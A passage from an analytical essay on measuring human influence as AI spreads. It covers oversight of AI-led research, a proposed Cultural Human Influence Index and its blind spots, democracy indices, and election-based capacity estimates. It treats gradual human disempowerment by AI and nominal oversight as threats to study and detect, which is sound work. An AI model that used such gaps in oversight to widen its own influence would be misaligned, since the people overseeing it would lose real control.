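A figure on AI's role inside a company can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an AI developer reports that its own AI system leads a quarter of its research projects, up from almost none six months earlier. That would be a rapid change in who does the work, but if people still supervise those projects, the percentage does not show how much influence they have over the work. If they examine each project and stop the bad ones, they may control as much as before, and perhaps more, because more research gets done. But they control very little of that work if they approve everything.

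A more elaborate proposal is the Cultural Human Influence Index, which Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, designed to track human influence over a country's culture. It is a weighted average of four parts:

- **Production:** the share of people's attention that goes to work made by people. If AI makes half of the video that a country watches and none of its music, and the two have equal weight, this part is 0.75.
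- **Selection:** the share of decisions about what to promote that have meaningful human oversight.
- **Participation:** the share of social time that people spend with each other instead of with AI.
- **Diversity:** the entropy of AI-made culture divided by the entropy of human-made culture, with a maximum of 1.

The selection part measures somewhat more than adoption. Oversight counts as meaningful only if a person has the authority to override the AI and records show that people do so often enough. This would expose managers who approve everything, but a minimum override rate might also lead them to overrule good recommendations. Citizens' assemblies would set the weights and the warning levels.

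The index could still miss slow change. A review would be triggered if any part fell by more than a set number of points within twelve months. If the limit were five points, a part that fell by four points a year could go from 90 to 10 in twenty years without triggering a review. Sahoo claims that cultural drift could not spread to politics and the economy undetected for longer than the warning period, but the argument depends on the drift being fast enough to cross the limit. Adding a comparison with scores from a fixed year would be a simple improvement.

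The baseline for diversity can also drift. If human-made culture has 4 bits of entropy and AI-made culture has 3, the diversity part is 0.75. If the entropies later fall to 2 bits and 1.5, the diversity part is still 0.75, even though both cultures have become much more uniform. Sahoo acknowledges this and suggests that the assemblies recalibrate the minimum. He also accepts that a community might freely choose more AI-made culture and so lower its own score. The index is still a proposal, and no country's score has been measured.

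Existing measures of democracy provide a long record for comparison. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) draws on a dataset that covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. Over 4,200 scholars and other experts help measure its more than 600 attributes. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes indices that use 155 indicators and cover 174 countries back to 1975. International IDEA does not combine the indices into one overall score, so an improvement in one aspect of democracy cannot hide a decline in another.

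Long records like these make it easier to see a trend that is too slow to notice from one year to the next, and they could reveal a government that used AI to rig elections or suppress protest. They are less likely to reveal elected officials who follow an AI's advice on everything, unless the experts learn of it. Researchers could add questions about this, but they would have no answers from before AI for comparison.

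Among the indicators Kulveit and colleagues list, the closest to joint capacity is how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. One way to estimate this is to study close local elections, because chance largely decides which party wins them. Suppose that councils adopt a certain policy 80 per cent of the time after a narrow win for one party and 20 per cent of the time after a narrow win for the other. The capacity from the election result to the policy is then 0.28 bits. If the figures moved to 55 and 45 per cent over the years as councils adopted AI advisers, the capacity would fall to 0.01 bits. The same fall could occur because the parties' voters had come to agree, so researchers would need to compare these councils with similar ones that had not adopted AI advisers.
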